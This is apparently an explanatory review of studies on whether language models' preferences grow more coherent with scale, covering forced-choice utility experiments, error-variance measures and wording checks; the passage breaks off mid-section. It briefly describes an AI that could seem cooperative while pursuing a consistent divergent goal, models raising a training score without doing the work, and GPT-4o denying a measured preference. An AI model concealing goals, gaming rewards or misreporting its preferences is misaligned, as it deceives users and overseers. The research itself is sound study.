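# Do AI preferences become more coherent with scale and capability? The empirical evidence

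## The question and the terms it needs

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, make choices through the text they produce. They choose between two answers to a test question, between two ways of repairing a program or, if asked, between two states of the world. Researchers disagree about whether those choices become more consistent as models improve. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) asked models to pick between pairs of outcomes and reported that larger models have more consistent preferences. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) gave models the same tasks many times and reported that failures vary more between attempts as tasks demand more reasoning or more actions.

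The two reports do not contradict each other, because one concerns preferences and the other mistakes, and their main experiments have no model in common. But they support opposite pictures of how an advanced AI system would go wrong, and the difference has practical consequences.

Suppose a hospital hands its purchasing to an AI system. If the system makes erratic mistakes, ordering too many gloves one week and the wrong syringes the next, the hospital can run each order several times and compare the results, cap order sizes, and have a person approve anything it cannot undo. If the system consistently favours one supplier, running it again will produce the same bad order, so someone has to work out what the system is in effect aiming at and change that. Hägele and colleagues saw this contrast on a small scale when averaging several answers from one model reduced the scatter but not the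 systematic error. A consistent wrong goal may also be harder to notice. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a machine-learning researcher whose essay began the second line of work, argued that such a system could seem cooperative until its goal diverged from its users' interests, whereas erratic behaviour would show at every stage of development.

The two groups' research priorities differ in the same way. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that developers should examine and alter models' values directly, not just correct their outputs. Hägele and colleagues expect failures more like industrial accidents, such as an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry. They would shift attention towards flaws in the goals that developers train into models, such as a training score that a model can raise without doing the intended work.

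### Preferences and utility

A preference is a comparison between options. A person choosing dinner from soup, curry and pizza prefers soup to curry if she ranks soup higher, whether or not she likes either dish. If she ranks them equally, she is indifferent between them.

Her preferences are complete if, for every pair of dishes, she either prefers one or is definitely indifferent. People often have gaps in their preferences without coming to harm. Someone who knows she wants soup doesn't need to decide how curry compares with pizza. Other gaps may be impossible to close. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of a person who cannot say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct. Being unable to compare two options differs from being indifferent between them. An indifferent diner will take the curry once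 the restaurant adds a free drink, but a diner who cannot compare the two dishes may still be unable to choose. Experiments that force a model to name one of two outcomes cannot directly show whether it is indifferent or unable to compare them.

Transitivity requires that if she prefers soup to curry and curry to pizza, she also prefers soup to pizza. If she prefers pizza to soup instead, her preferences form a circle. The best-known argument against circular preferences is that they cost money. Suppose she holds a voucher for soup and will pay a dealer ten cents to exchange any dish for one she likes better. She pays to swap soup for pizza, then pizza for curry, then curry for soup. She now has the voucher she started with and thirty cents less, and the dealer can begin again. Philosophers call this a money pump. It works only if she will always pay something for the next swap, however many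 she has already made. She might well stop once she noticed what was happening, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats that assumption as open to dispute.

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome so that the preferred outcome always has the higher number. If someone prefers soup to curry and curry to pizza, the numbers could be 3, 2 and 1, or 300, 2 and 1, since only the order matters in this basic version. For a finite list of outcomes, such numbers exist exactly when the preferences are complete and transitive, a standard result in economics notes such as *Choice, Preferences and Utility*. A utility function is therefore a compact record of a ranking, and having one does not imply pleasure or an inner plan.

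People and AI models seldom meet these conditions perfectly, so researchers treat coherence as a matter of degree. Preference coherence is the degree to which a model's choices between outcomes fit one consistent ranking or utility function. This definition does not require a model to feel anything. A model's choices can fit a ranking even if, as some philosophers hold, preferences are states of mind and machines lack them.

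A researcher can find out what the diner prefers by asking her, which yields a stated preference, or by watching what she orders, which yields a revealed one. The two can differ, since she may say she prefers the soup and then order pizza. They are harder to distinguish in language models, because answering a question is itself behaviour. Mazeika and colleagues mainly collected stated preferences, by describing two outcomes and asking which the model would prefer. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, also asked each model to name its choice, but then required it to carry out the task it had picked. They call a preference "revealed" only when the choice has consequences for the chooser, and object to using the word when a model only reasons about a hypothetical case, such as being in control of a runaway trolley.

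### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the model gives every possible next token a score, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and uses them to pick a token at random, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how much sampling favours high scores. Each token's probability is proportional to exp(score ÷ temperature). If "A" and "B" are the only possible answers and "A" scores one point higher, the model answers "A" about 73 per cent of the time at temperature 1, about 62 per cent at temperature 2 and about 88 per cent at temperature 0.5. At temperature zero the software always takes the top-scoring token.

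This kind of variation is not in itself a defect. A model that is indifferent between two options, and has no habit of picking the first, should give each label half of the probability. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) makes this point for short answers, where researchers can read the probabilities directly instead of estimating them from repeated draws. Mazeika and colleagues used repeated draws, asking each model most of their questions ten times at temperature 1. When they tried other temperatures on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the average preferences barely changed.

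Repeated attempts at the same question can diverge more when the answers are longer. A one-letter reply requires sampling only one token, but a chain of reasoning may require thousands, and the model computes each one from the text so far. A chance difference early on can therefore change the rest of the answer. Hägele and colleagues took at least thirty samples per question in most of their experiments. On their two multiple-choice benchmarks, they also varied the worked examples that the model saw beforehand.

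To describe the resulting errors they borrowed two terms from statistics, bias and variance, which are easiest to see on an archery target. An archer with a crooked sight puts every arrow in a tight group to the right of the bullseye. Her error is nearly all bias, the systematic part, which remains however many arrows she shoots. An archer with an unsteady hand scatters arrows on all sides, so that their average position is the bullseye itself. Her error is all variance, the part that comes from differences between shots. (Bias in this sense has nothing to do with prejudice.) The two parts add up exactly if one squares the distances:

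average squared miss = (distance from the bullseye to the centre of the group)² + average squared distance of the arrows from that centre

If two arrows land 3 and 5 centimetres to the right of the bullseye, their average position is 4 centimetres to the right. The average squared miss is 17, of which bias contributes 16 and variance 1. Variance is therefore one seventeenth of the error, about 6 per cent. Hägele and colleagues call this share error-incoherence. At 0 a model makes the same error every time, and at 1 its error has no systematic part. The share doesn't measure how large the error is. Two arrows that land half a centimetre to either side of the bullseye also give a value of 1, even though both nearly hit it.

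Statistics textbooks usually treat each arrow as a separate model trained on different data. Hägele and colleagues use one trained model and treat each of its attempts at a task as an arrow. This suits their question of how a given system will behave when someone uses it repeatedly.

Measuring bias also requires a correct answer to compare against. A chemistry question has one, and a repaired program can be checked against its tests. "Would you rather receive a kayak or a horse?" has no correct answer, so nobody can compute error-incoherence for it. Conversely, a wrong answer in chemistry is little evidence of what a model prefers. This is the main obstacle to comparing the two lead studies, and a larger sample of models would not remove it.

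### Three things called "scale"

Claims that coherence rises or falls "with scale" can refer to a model's size, its capability, or how long it reasons and acts. Size usually means the number of parameters, which are the values that training adjusts, but people often include the amount of training too. Capability is how well the model performs on tests of knowledge or skill. Length is the number of tokens a model writes while thinking, or the number of actions it takes. All three tend to rise together, but a newer model with better training can outscore an older one several times its size, and the same model can think much longer about one question than another.

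Mazeika and colleagues write of scale, and their models run from half a billion to 405 billion parameters. Their main graphs, however, line the models up by accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Capability is therefore what they track, while size, training data and developer change along with it in ways that the graphs cannot separate. Length hardly enters, because the standard prompt asks for a bare "A" or "B". (MMLU has since lost much of its use for this purpose. Wang and colleagues replaced it with a composite index, since many of their twenty models score close to the top.)

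Hägele and colleagues mainly vary the length of a model's reasoning. They compare questions that prompt longer reasoning with questions that prompt less, and longer with shorter attempts at the same question. Harder questions usually take longer, so the first comparison mixes length with difficulty. They also change the thinking budget, a setting for how much a model should reason. In separate experiments they vary model size, mostly with Qwen3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. They call size an "imperfect proxy for intelligence".

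A finding about length therefore does not refute a finding about capability. Hägele and colleagues connect the two because they expect people to give more powerful models longer and more complex work. If they are right, models could become steadier on any fixed task and still produce more erratic failures in practice, because their tasks would be longer and more complex.

### Four things called "coherence"

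The term "coherence" is even less precise. It may mean that a system ranks outcomes consistently, gives stable answers when questions are reworded, acts in line with what it says, or reaches the same outcome across runs, where a run is one complete attempt at a task. A system can have any one of these properties and lack the other three. Four hypothetical assistants that answer questions about dinner and also place the order can illustrate this.

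- **A consistent ranking alone.** Asked in English, the assistant always puts soup above curry and both above pizza. Asked in French, it reverses the whole list. When it places the order it picks a dish at random. Within either language its ranking is flawless, but the ranking does not survive translation or guide what it buys.
- **Stability under rewording alone.** The assistant gives the same answers in every language and phrasing, and the answers go round in a circle: soup over curry, curry over pizza, pizza over soup. It also orders at random.
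- **Agreement between words and actions alone.** For each question the assistant tosses a coin, announces the winning dish and orders exactly that. It keeps its word every time. Its picks follow no ranking, a reworded question gets a new toss, and tomorrow's order may differ from today's.
- **Sameness across runs alone.** The assistant always takes whichever option comes first. The same prompt gets the same result a thousand times out of a thousand. Asked "soup or curry", "curry or pizza" and "pizza or soup", it goes round in a circle, and if the tester swaps the options its answers flip. It will declare for soup and then order curry from a menu that lists curry first.

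That last assistant resembles an example critics have used against the repeated-sampling measure. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that, under the measure's definition, a rock is extremely coherent, and so is a broken model that gives the same answer to every input.

Mazeika and colleagues mainly test whether a model ranks outcomes consistently, and they also check the effect of rewording. Hägele and colleagues measure how consistent a model is across runs, mainly by the share of its error that comes from variance. For open-ended safety questions, where bias is not well defined, they report how much the answers themselves vary. Like Mazeika and colleagues, Wang and colleagues look for a consistent ranking, but of tasks that the model must then perform. Sohl-Dickstein asked the raters in his 2023 survey about a single fixed utility function, self-consistent goals and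 self-undermining behaviour in one question, so his result is hard to assign to any one of the four meanings.

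## Forced-choice experiments on preferences

Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to compare two outcomes at a time and sampled each answer independently. Answers collected this way can contradict one another, and the less they do so, the stronger the case that a single ranking lies behind them. Asking a model to sort 500 outcomes into one list would not provide this evidence, because a single list cannot contain contradictions.

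### From 500 outcomes to 180,000 answers

The list consists of short descriptions of events. Some happen to the model, such as "You receive a kayak" or "You become a fry cook at McDonald's", and others happen to the world, such as global poverty falling by 10 per cent, an asteroid devastating the Earth, or Japan granting citizenship to a selection of AIs. Each question shows two of these events, labelled A and B, and asks which implied state of the world the model would prefer. The format does not allow the model to decline, call the options equal or give reasons.

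Some models favour one letter whatever it stands for, so the team presented each pair in both orders, ten times per order at temperature 1. If a model chooses the kayak over the horse nine times out of ten when the kayak is option A and seven times out of ten when it is option B, it has chosen the kayak 16 times out of 20, and the estimated probability of choosing it is 80 per cent. A model that always answers "A" chooses each item in a pair 10 times out of 20, which the method records as indifference.

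Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 possible pairs. Mazeika and colleagues tested 8,965 of them, roughly 7 per cent, and collected almost 180,000 answers from each model. They used earlier answers to choose later pairs. Each outcome first appears in two random pairs, which give a rough ranking. The software then selects up to 500 untested pairs whose outcomes are close in that ranking and have had few comparisons, asks the model about them, updates the ranking and repeats. Close pairs are more informative, since almost any model that understands the question will prefer a kayak to an asteroid strike, but its choice between a kayak and a horse is harder to predict. For the same number of questions, this procedure produced more accurate results than picking pairs at random.

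### The Thurstonian model

A plain ranking can record that the kayak is above the horse, but it cannot explain why the kayak wins 80 per cent of the time and not always. The team therefore used a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who devised it in the 1920s to describe human judgements. It gives each outcome a bell-shaped spread of utilities with a mean, μ, and a variance, σ². One can picture the language model drawing a utility for each of the two options every time it answers, and picking whichever draw is higher. The probability that it picks x over y is then

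P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. If x has mean 1, y has mean 0 and both variances are 0.5, the square root is 1, and Φ(1) is about 0.84. The model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. With variances of 2 instead, the square root is 2, Φ(0.5) is about 0.69, and the preference for x falls to 69 per cent although the means have not moved.

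Fitting the model means finding the 1,000 numbers, a mean and a variance for each outcome, that best reproduce the observed frequencies. The team then tested the fit on held-out pairs, which were not used in the fitting. The main measure of preference coherence is the share of held-out pairs in which the outcome with the higher mean is also the one that the language model chose more often.

This score ignores the strength of a preference, so a win by 11 answers to 9 counts as much as a win by 20 to 0. It is also measured on random held-out pairs, whereas the pairs used for fitting were chosen to be close. Random pairs often contain outcomes that are far apart, such as the kayak and the asteroid, which makes them easier to predict. An accuracy of 92 per cent therefore does not mean that the fit would predict 92 per cent of choices between a kayak and a horse.

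### The trends

Mazeika and colleagues released the work in February 2025 and published it at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference. The conference version includes a comparison with a simulated model that picks "A" or "B" by coin toss. The table shows the results for this simulated model and for OpenAI's GPT-4o, along with each measure's correlation with MMLU scores across models. The paper gives cycle rates as logarithms, which are converted to percentages here.

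| Measure | Coin tosses | GPT-4o | Correlation with MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 58.7% | 90.3% | 0.87 |
| Accuracy on held-out pairs | 50.3% | 92.0% | 0.76 |
| Triads that form a cycle | about 33% | about 2.5% | −0.79 (with the logarithm) |

Confidence is the share of answers that go to the more popular option. Even random answers usually score above 50 per cent, because twenty coin tosses rarely split evenly. Mazeika and colleagues treat rising confidence as a sign of growing completeness, but warn that confidence alone cannot show whether the preferences are coherent or "merely random arrangements". Confidence is also an imperfect measure of completeness, because someone who is definitely indifferent between two dishes has complete preferences but would score about 50 per cent.

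Testing for cycles addresses that doubt. Three outcomes form a triad of three pairs, and since each pair can go either way, there are eight possible patterns. Two of them are circular, so a model choosing at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of triads on average. The published figure for random choice is about 33 per cent, so the procedure must differ somewhat from three simple coin tosses. The conference version refers readers to an appendix for details of the cycle test, but that appendix lists the study's limitations instead.

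According to the text, the cycle rate drops below 1 per cent in the largest models, but this cannot be true of all the most capable ones. GPT-4o has a rate of 2.5 per cent, a tenth of the theoretical chance rate, and it has the highest MMLU score of the 21 models that Mazeika and colleagues compare in their chart of similarities between models.

### How much of the trend is decisiveness?

Cycle rates can fall even if a model's ranking never changes. Suppose a model ranks soup above curry and curry above pizza, and picks the higher-ranked dish in any pair with probability p. Its answers form a cycle if it picks the higher-ranked dish in soup–curry and curry–pizza but not in soup–pizza, which has probability p × p × (1 − p). They also form a cycle if it picks the higher-ranked dish only in soup–pizza, which has probability (1 − p) × (1 − p) × p. The total is p × (1 − p), which falls as p rises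 from 1/2 to 1.

The model produces cycles in 25 per cent of triads when p is 50 per cent, which is the chance rate. The rate falls to 21 per cent when p is 70 per cent, 9 per cent when it is 90 per cent and 1 per cent when it is 99 per cent. Only how firmly the model expresses its preferences has changed, but a graph of these figures against p would make it look as if the model were acquiring consistent preferences.

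Real models are surer about outcomes that are far apart, which lowers the rates further. If the three dishes have Thurstonian means of 2, 1 and 0 and variances of 0.5, the model picks the better of two neighbours 84 per cent of the time and soup over pizza 98 per cent of the time, and about 4 per cent of triads are circular. Variances of 2 raise the figure to about 16 per cent. This probably explains how GPT-4o can combine an average confidence of 90 per cent with so few cycles. (Taking the majority of twenty answers before looking for cycles would shrink the effect of noise, though close pairs would still suffer from it.)

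Accuracy on held-out pairs has the same weakness. If a model prefers x to y but picks x only 55 per cent of the time, twenty answers will favour y in about a quarter of experiments and split evenly in about a sixth. A model with perfectly consistent but weak preferences would often appear to contradict them.

Decisiveness without a ranking, however, does not lower the cycle rate. A model that settled each pair by a coin toss and then always repeated that answer would have 100 per cent confidence, but it would have cycles in a quarter of its triads and score about 50 per cent on held-out pairs. GPT-4o's results are therefore good evidence that it has a ranking of these outcomes, but the difference between GPT-4o and a weak model is poorer evidence that the weak model lacks one. Comparing cycle rates between models with equal confidence would help to settle whether it does.

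### Probes and convergence

The experiments described so far use only models' written answers. Mazeika and colleagues also looked at activations, the numbers that a network computes internally as it reads. They showed a model one outcome at a time, with no alternative, and trained a linear probe to estimate the outcome's utility from the activations. A linear probe only multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, so if it succeeds, the information must already be present in an accessible form.

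Mazeika and colleagues tested the probes on three Llama models from Meta, with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters. The probes predicted choices little better than chance in the smaller models, but in the larger ones they came close to the accuracy of utilities fitted directly to the answers. They also measured the probes' errors at each layer of four models, two Llama and two Qwen. Errors fell towards the later layers and were lower in the larger models. Since the pattern holds in both families, this is some of the better evidence that size matters.

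The probe results are not fully independent evidence, though, because the team trained the probes on utilities fitted to each model's own answers. If a small model's answers are noisy, its fitted utilities will be noisy too, and no probe can predict noise. A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information when it chooses. For example, a probe that accurately predicted a city's population would show that the network had encoded the population, but it wouldn't be evidence that the network wanted cities to be large.

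The last trend is that more capable models had more similar utilities, even when they came from different developers. The team compared each pair of models using the cosine similarity between their two lists of 500 mean utilities. Cosine similarity equals the ordinary correlation if the utilities average zero. Mazeika and colleagues call the trend utility convergence and suggest that the cause is pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict vast amounts of text, because developers train on much of the same text.

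Noise alone can also produce part of this pattern. If two models have identical preferences but noise accounts for half the variance in their fitted utilities, the correlation between those utilities will be only 0.5. If better models cut the noise to a tenth of the variance, the correlation rises to 0.9 with no change in what either model prefers. The strongest figure on convergence, a correlation of −0.98 between MMLU score and the spread of utilities among models with similar scores, also deserves less weight than its size suggests. The team calculated each point from a model and its four nearest neighbours, so adjacent points share most of their models, which smooths the curve.

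Mazeika and colleagues raise another difficulty in the conference version, which is that the prompts never specify what the world is like before the event. A model that believes cancer has already been cured may place little value on hearing that it has been, so two models with the same values but different beliefs could give different answers. They report that this distorts the results little in practice.

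Later work suggests that models may converge on more than one set of preferences. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) gave newer models choices between risky options and found two clusters: reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and conversational models. Correlations between models in different clusters were typically about 0.6 or lower. Gambles are a much narrower subject than the earlier experiments covered, so this does not refute the earlier result, but it does show that strong models can fall into distinct groups.

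### The models tested

It is hard to say what drives the trends because the reported totals don't show which models each trend is based on. Mazeika and colleagues write that they tested 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models, but their appendix lists 33 used for "most experiments", 28 of them open. The conference version repeats both numbers. Its chart of convergence shows 18 open models and three from OpenAI, so the lower count may refer to that set.

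All 33 are chat models, which developers trained further after pre-training to behave as assistants. None is newer than December 2024. The proprietary ones are GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2, and the open ones come from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and OLMo families. The list contains no reasoning models and no base models, which have had only pre-training. The conference version appeared in late 2025 but added neither.

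The experiments included no base models, which makes it harder to tell why utilities converge. If shared pre-training text makes utilities similar, base models should converge too. If they do not, a more likely cause is that developers all train their assistants towards similar ideals of helpfulness and harmlessness.

The training that turns a base model into an assistant also varies along with MMLU scores, since Meta used different methods for Llama 2 (2023) and Llama 3.3 (2024). A cleaner design would follow a single model through its training, or compare base and chat versions of the same model at several sizes.

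### Repetitions on newer models

Accuracy on held-out pairs remains high for newer models. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted Thurstonian utilities to the choices of seven such models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, separately for each of four kinds of outcome. Across the 28 fits, the average accuracy was 94.4 per cent and the lowest was 88.9 per cent.

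The small model among them, Qwen3.5 9B, has 9 billion parameters and did almost as well as the rest, averaging 93.6 per cent. If that result holds for other small models, consistency depends more on how well developers train a model than on how many parameters it has.

But the test was narrower than the original. Three of the four kinds of outcome were numbers of lives saved, among followers of a religion, members of a species or citizens of a country. When the numbers differ, a model can often score well by preferring the larger one. Political policies can't be ranked this way, and they had the lowest average accuracy, at 92.1 per cent. Zhou and Ackerman also fitted each kind of outcome separately, so no model had to compare policies with lives saved. They wanted rankings for a later experiment on behaviour and did not examine how accuracy changes with capability.

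Other studies have changed parts of the procedure. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) uses all 10,296 pairs from a list of 144 scenarios and repeats each ten times, which removes any effect of choosing pairs adaptively. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) also uses every pair, from a shortened list of 50 outcomes. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses the probabilities of the two answers directly instead of sampling, and gives all outcomes the same variance.

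A more basic challenge is that a single noisy ranking may be the wrong way to describe a model's preferences. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested seven open models, including the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 14B and GPT-OSS 20B, on every pair of items within each of four 50-item lists. Two lists were used for questions of judgement, namely which of two jokes is funnier and which of two people a runaway car should hit. The other two were used for factual questions about which American city has more people and which isotope has the longer half-life.

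Suppose a model picks x over y 60 per cent of the time and y over z 70 per cent of the time. If its choices come from a single ranking with equal noise on every item, it should pick x over z at least 70 per cent of the time, the higher of the two rates. Chawla and colleagues found larger violations of this rule than such a ranking could plausibly produce, even when they kept the wording and the order of the options fixed.

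Some violations are compatible with Mazeika and colleagues' utility model, which allows the noise to differ between outcomes. Suppose x, y and z have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and variances of 0.1, 0.1 and 4. The formula then predicts that the AI will choose x over y 99 per cent of the time but x over z only 84 per cent. This breaks the rule even though the ranking is consistent. Other violations are more serious. GPT-OSS chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman over the athlete. No set of mean utilities can reproduce this cycle.

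Chawla and colleagues propose that such a model switches between several rankings, each consistent in itself. On the car dilemmas, their estimates of the effective number of rankings ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1. Neither size nor subject neatly explains the differences, since the estimate for the same Gemma model was about three for jokes. The larger estimates are rough because the method became less reliable on simulated data with five rankings.

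A model with this kind of mixture can still score very well on the original test. If it follows one ranking in 80 per cent of its answers and the reverse in the other 20, the majority choice on every pair fits the first ranking. Given enough answers, accuracy on held-out pairs would approach 100 per cent. But a user who asked once would have a one-in-five chance of getting an answer that follows the reverse ranking.

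### From a ranking to a value system

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge in language models "in a meaningful sense". In the conference version, they explain that they use "utility" in its technical sense, as a coordinate system for whatever values an agent holds. In that sense, a model has values if its choices fit a utility function, as most of GPT-4o's do. They concede that the language of utility poorly suits some moral views, such as absolute prohibitions, which would require infinite utilities. They also removed the word "genuine" where the conclusion mentions internal utilities.

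*Utility Engineering and EnigmaEval*, a newsletter issue from the Center for AI Safety, where most of the team works, makes a stronger claim, describing models as "optimizing for internally learned values". A utility function alone doesn't establish that, since it only records a ranking. The team also offers evidence from choices between lotteries and from free-form questions, which the largest models answered with their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time.

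Even the narrower claim, that value systems emerge as models improve, depends on the weaker models having understood the question. To answer it, a model must read two descriptions, remember which letter belongs to which, understand that it should choose the better state of the world, and reply with the matching letter. Failure at any of these steps looks like a weak or inconsistent preference. A model that always says "A" may be expressing indifference, as Mazeika and colleagues believe, or it may not have understood the task.

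Measuring capability with MMLU makes this problem worse, because MMLU is also answered with letters. A model that confuses the letters will do badly on MMLU and also seem to have incoherent preferences, so the two scores would rise together even if all the models had equally consistent preferences.

The factual lists used by Chawla and colleagues show how a control experiment might work. On city populations, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 appeared to mix almost five rankings, while Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 31B needed only one. Cities have one correct order of size, so the extra rankings must come from ignorance or confusion rather than competing values. But OLMo needed only one ranking for half-lives. A proper test of the objection would give the original models easy factual pairs in the same A/B format. If accuracy on those pairs rose with MMLU as steeply as it did for preferences, understanding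 would be the simpler explanation.

This objection is weak for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, which can plainly follow the instructions. It implies that the trend should flatten once models can read the question reliably. Qwen3.5 9B's good score is consistent with that, but one model's result on an easier test cannot confirm it.

A capable model could also choose consistently by tracking a simple feature of the descriptions, without having a value system. For example, if a model always chose the longer of the two descriptions, its answers would never form a cycle and would fit a utility function perfectly, with the number of letters as the utility. More realistically, a model might choose by how pleasant or harmful an event sounds. Any model that has learned what people generally welcome could use that knowledge to rank a fall in poverty near the top and an asteroid strike near the bottom. Different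 models would then produce similar rankings, and a linear probe would probably find the feature in their activations. Better reading and better knowledge of human opinion could therefore explain all the main trends.

Mazeika and colleagues reply that utilities have far more structure than simple biases, and their best examples are specific trade-offs. GPT-4o's choices imply that it would give up roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although the same model may deny this preference if asked directly. The pleasantness of the event does not explain that ratio, because saving a life is equally welcome in both countries. Something else in the text must influence the choices. It could as easily be a learned association with a country's name as a considered view about whose life matters more, since either would produce a transitive ranking.

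## Changes of wording, order and answer options

The estimate that GPT-4o would give up ten American lives for one Japanese life comes from questions asked in one way. If the model has a ranking of those outcomes, that ranking should stay the same when a researcher asks in Spanish, swaps the two options or labels them 1 and 2.

Preferences that change with the wording can lose someone as much money as circular ones. Suppose the diner prefers soup when asked in English and curry when asked in French. Testing for cycles in either language alone would reveal no problem, but a bilingual dealer could charge her ten cents to swap curry for soup in English, then another ten cents to swap back in French.

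Some changes to a question can justify a different answer. A diner, for example, may have good reason to choose differently if the waiter gives her an hour to think or asks what she would order for a sick child. Much of the disagreement between the studies is about which changes should make no difference.

### Five checks on two models

Mazeika and colleagues varied their own questions in five ways and estimated the utilities again each time:

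- **Language.** They translated the questions and outcomes from English into Arabic, Chinese, French, Korean, Russian and Spanish.
- **Syntax.** They changed capital letters, punctuation and spacing, and added typing errors.
- **Framing.** They replaced "Which option do you prefer?" with phrases such as "Which of these choices would you select?"
- **Labels.** They replaced A and B with pairs such as Red and Blue, Alpha and Beta, 1 and 2, or X and Y.
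- **Context.** They put the question after a long software-engineering exchange, in which a user supplies some code and a bug report and the model replies with a repair.

They then correlated the lists of mean utilities from the different versions and found high correlations in all five checks. In the software check they also followed seven outcomes through ten points in the logs. GPT-4o-mini's utilities hardly drifted, with fitted slopes between −0.06 and 0.07 on a scale that runs from about −3 to 3. (Whether a model's aims drift during a long task of its own is a separate question.)

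The language check is the most impressive of these, because translation replaces nearly every word, so the ranking can't depend on particular English phrases. It could still depend on how pleasant an event sounds, since a good translation preserves that.

A high correlation is also easier to get than it may seem, because any two versions that put the asteroid strike near the bottom and the fall in global poverty near the top will correlate to some extent, even if they rank kayaks and horses differently. The team's baseline doesn't account for this, since it was a set of random utilities, which should correlate with nothing.

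The larger gap is that the checks cover only GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Of the 21 models that Mazeika and colleagues rank by MMLU score in their chart of similarities, 15 score below GPT-4o-mini, so the checks cannot show whether robustness grows with size or capability. Repeating them on the Qwen2.5 models, which range from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, could help answer this. But small models give noisier answers, so their correlations would be lower even if wording had no effect. A fair test would compare the correlation between two wordings with the correlation between two repetitions of the same wording.

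### When a model always answers "A"

GPT-4o answered "A" when asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, whichever option came first. It chose the money in both orders when Mazeika and colleagues raised the sum to $10,000, and the car in both orders when they lowered it to $1,000. Such order effects seem to have a consistent direction within each model. In a small sample of pairs on which the models had no firm preference, GPT-4o often favoured "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B".

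When a model always picks A, whichever order the options are in, Mazeika and colleagues conclude that it is expressing indifference in the only way the question allows. A person who didn't care might do the same. On this view, averaging the two orders correctly gives an even split. One could instead conclude that the models have no real preferences in these cases and that the format is producing the answers.

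The trouble is that several kinds of behaviour produce an average near 50 per cent:

| Behaviour | Picks the kayak when it is A | Picks the kayak when it is B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm preference for the kayak | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always answers "A" | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Prefers the kayak, with a strong pull towards "A" | nearly 100% | 12% | 56% |

The last row uses the token scores a model computes before it answers. Suppose GPT-4o's preference for the kayak over the horse adds 2 points to the score of the kayak's letter. With no pull towards either letter, it would pick the kayak 88 per cent of the time at temperature 1. Suppose a pull towards "A" also adds 4 points to that letter's score. When the kayak is A, the two effects add up to 6 points and the model almost always picks it. When the kayak is B, the pull outweighs the preference by 2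 points, so the model picks the kayak only 12 per cent of the time.

If the pull is 6 points, the average falls to 51 per cent, and in most experiments all twenty answers would be "A". The model would then look indifferent although it has a clear preference. Averaging correctly shows indifference when the model has no preference and chooses by letter alone. When the letter outweighs a preference, averaging still gives the right direction, given enough answers, but makes the preference look much weaker than it is.

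Mazeika and colleagues support their reading by reporting that, across a wide range of models, utilities fitted to averaged answers predict held-out choices markedly better than utilities fitted without averaging. This is a good reason to average but weaker evidence of indifference, because averaging would improve the fit by cancelling a constant bias towards one letter, whatever its cause.

Small changes to the sums of money would be a better test. A model that is indifferent between $3,000 and the car should take $3,500 over the car. If it still answers "A" in both orders, interpreting this as indifference leads to a contradiction, because the car would be exactly as good as both $3,000 and $3,500, yet the model would presumably prefer the larger sum. Sums of $1,000, $3,000 and $10,000 are too far apart to show whether this happens.

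Averaging over both orders can also make inconsistent answers look coherent. An assistant that always picks the first option can give circular answers about soup, curry and pizza, but its averaged answers show indifference between all three, which is perfectly coherent. The average may describe its tastes fairly, but it is a poor guide to what the assistant will do. If a hospital's purchasing system always picks the first supplier listed, the average shows no preference, even though the first supplier listed gets all the business.

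Mazeika and colleagues add that order effects become rare in larger models, citing the rise in average confidence. This evidence is indirect, because a model that chooses at random also has low confidence. Counting the pairs on which each model's choice changes with the order would show directly whether order effects become rarer, and the experiment already collects the answers needed to do this.

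### Survey scales and cover letters

Before this dispute, *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-Laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) and *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (Rozen and colleagues, 2024) examined whether language models hold consistent values. Mazeika and colleagues complain that this earlier work tends to treat preferences as isolated quiz answers, not as parts of one system.

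The main independent challenge since then comes from Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), three computer scientists at MIT. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, they tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. They mostly set the temperature to zero and averaged three repetitions, so random sampling explains little of what they found.

Their first experiment used 180 questions from international opinion surveys, each with a four-point scale. They varied whether "Very important" came first or last, and whether they asked for the number of an answer or its full text. Neither change affects what the question means, but these changes often moved the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human surveys, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

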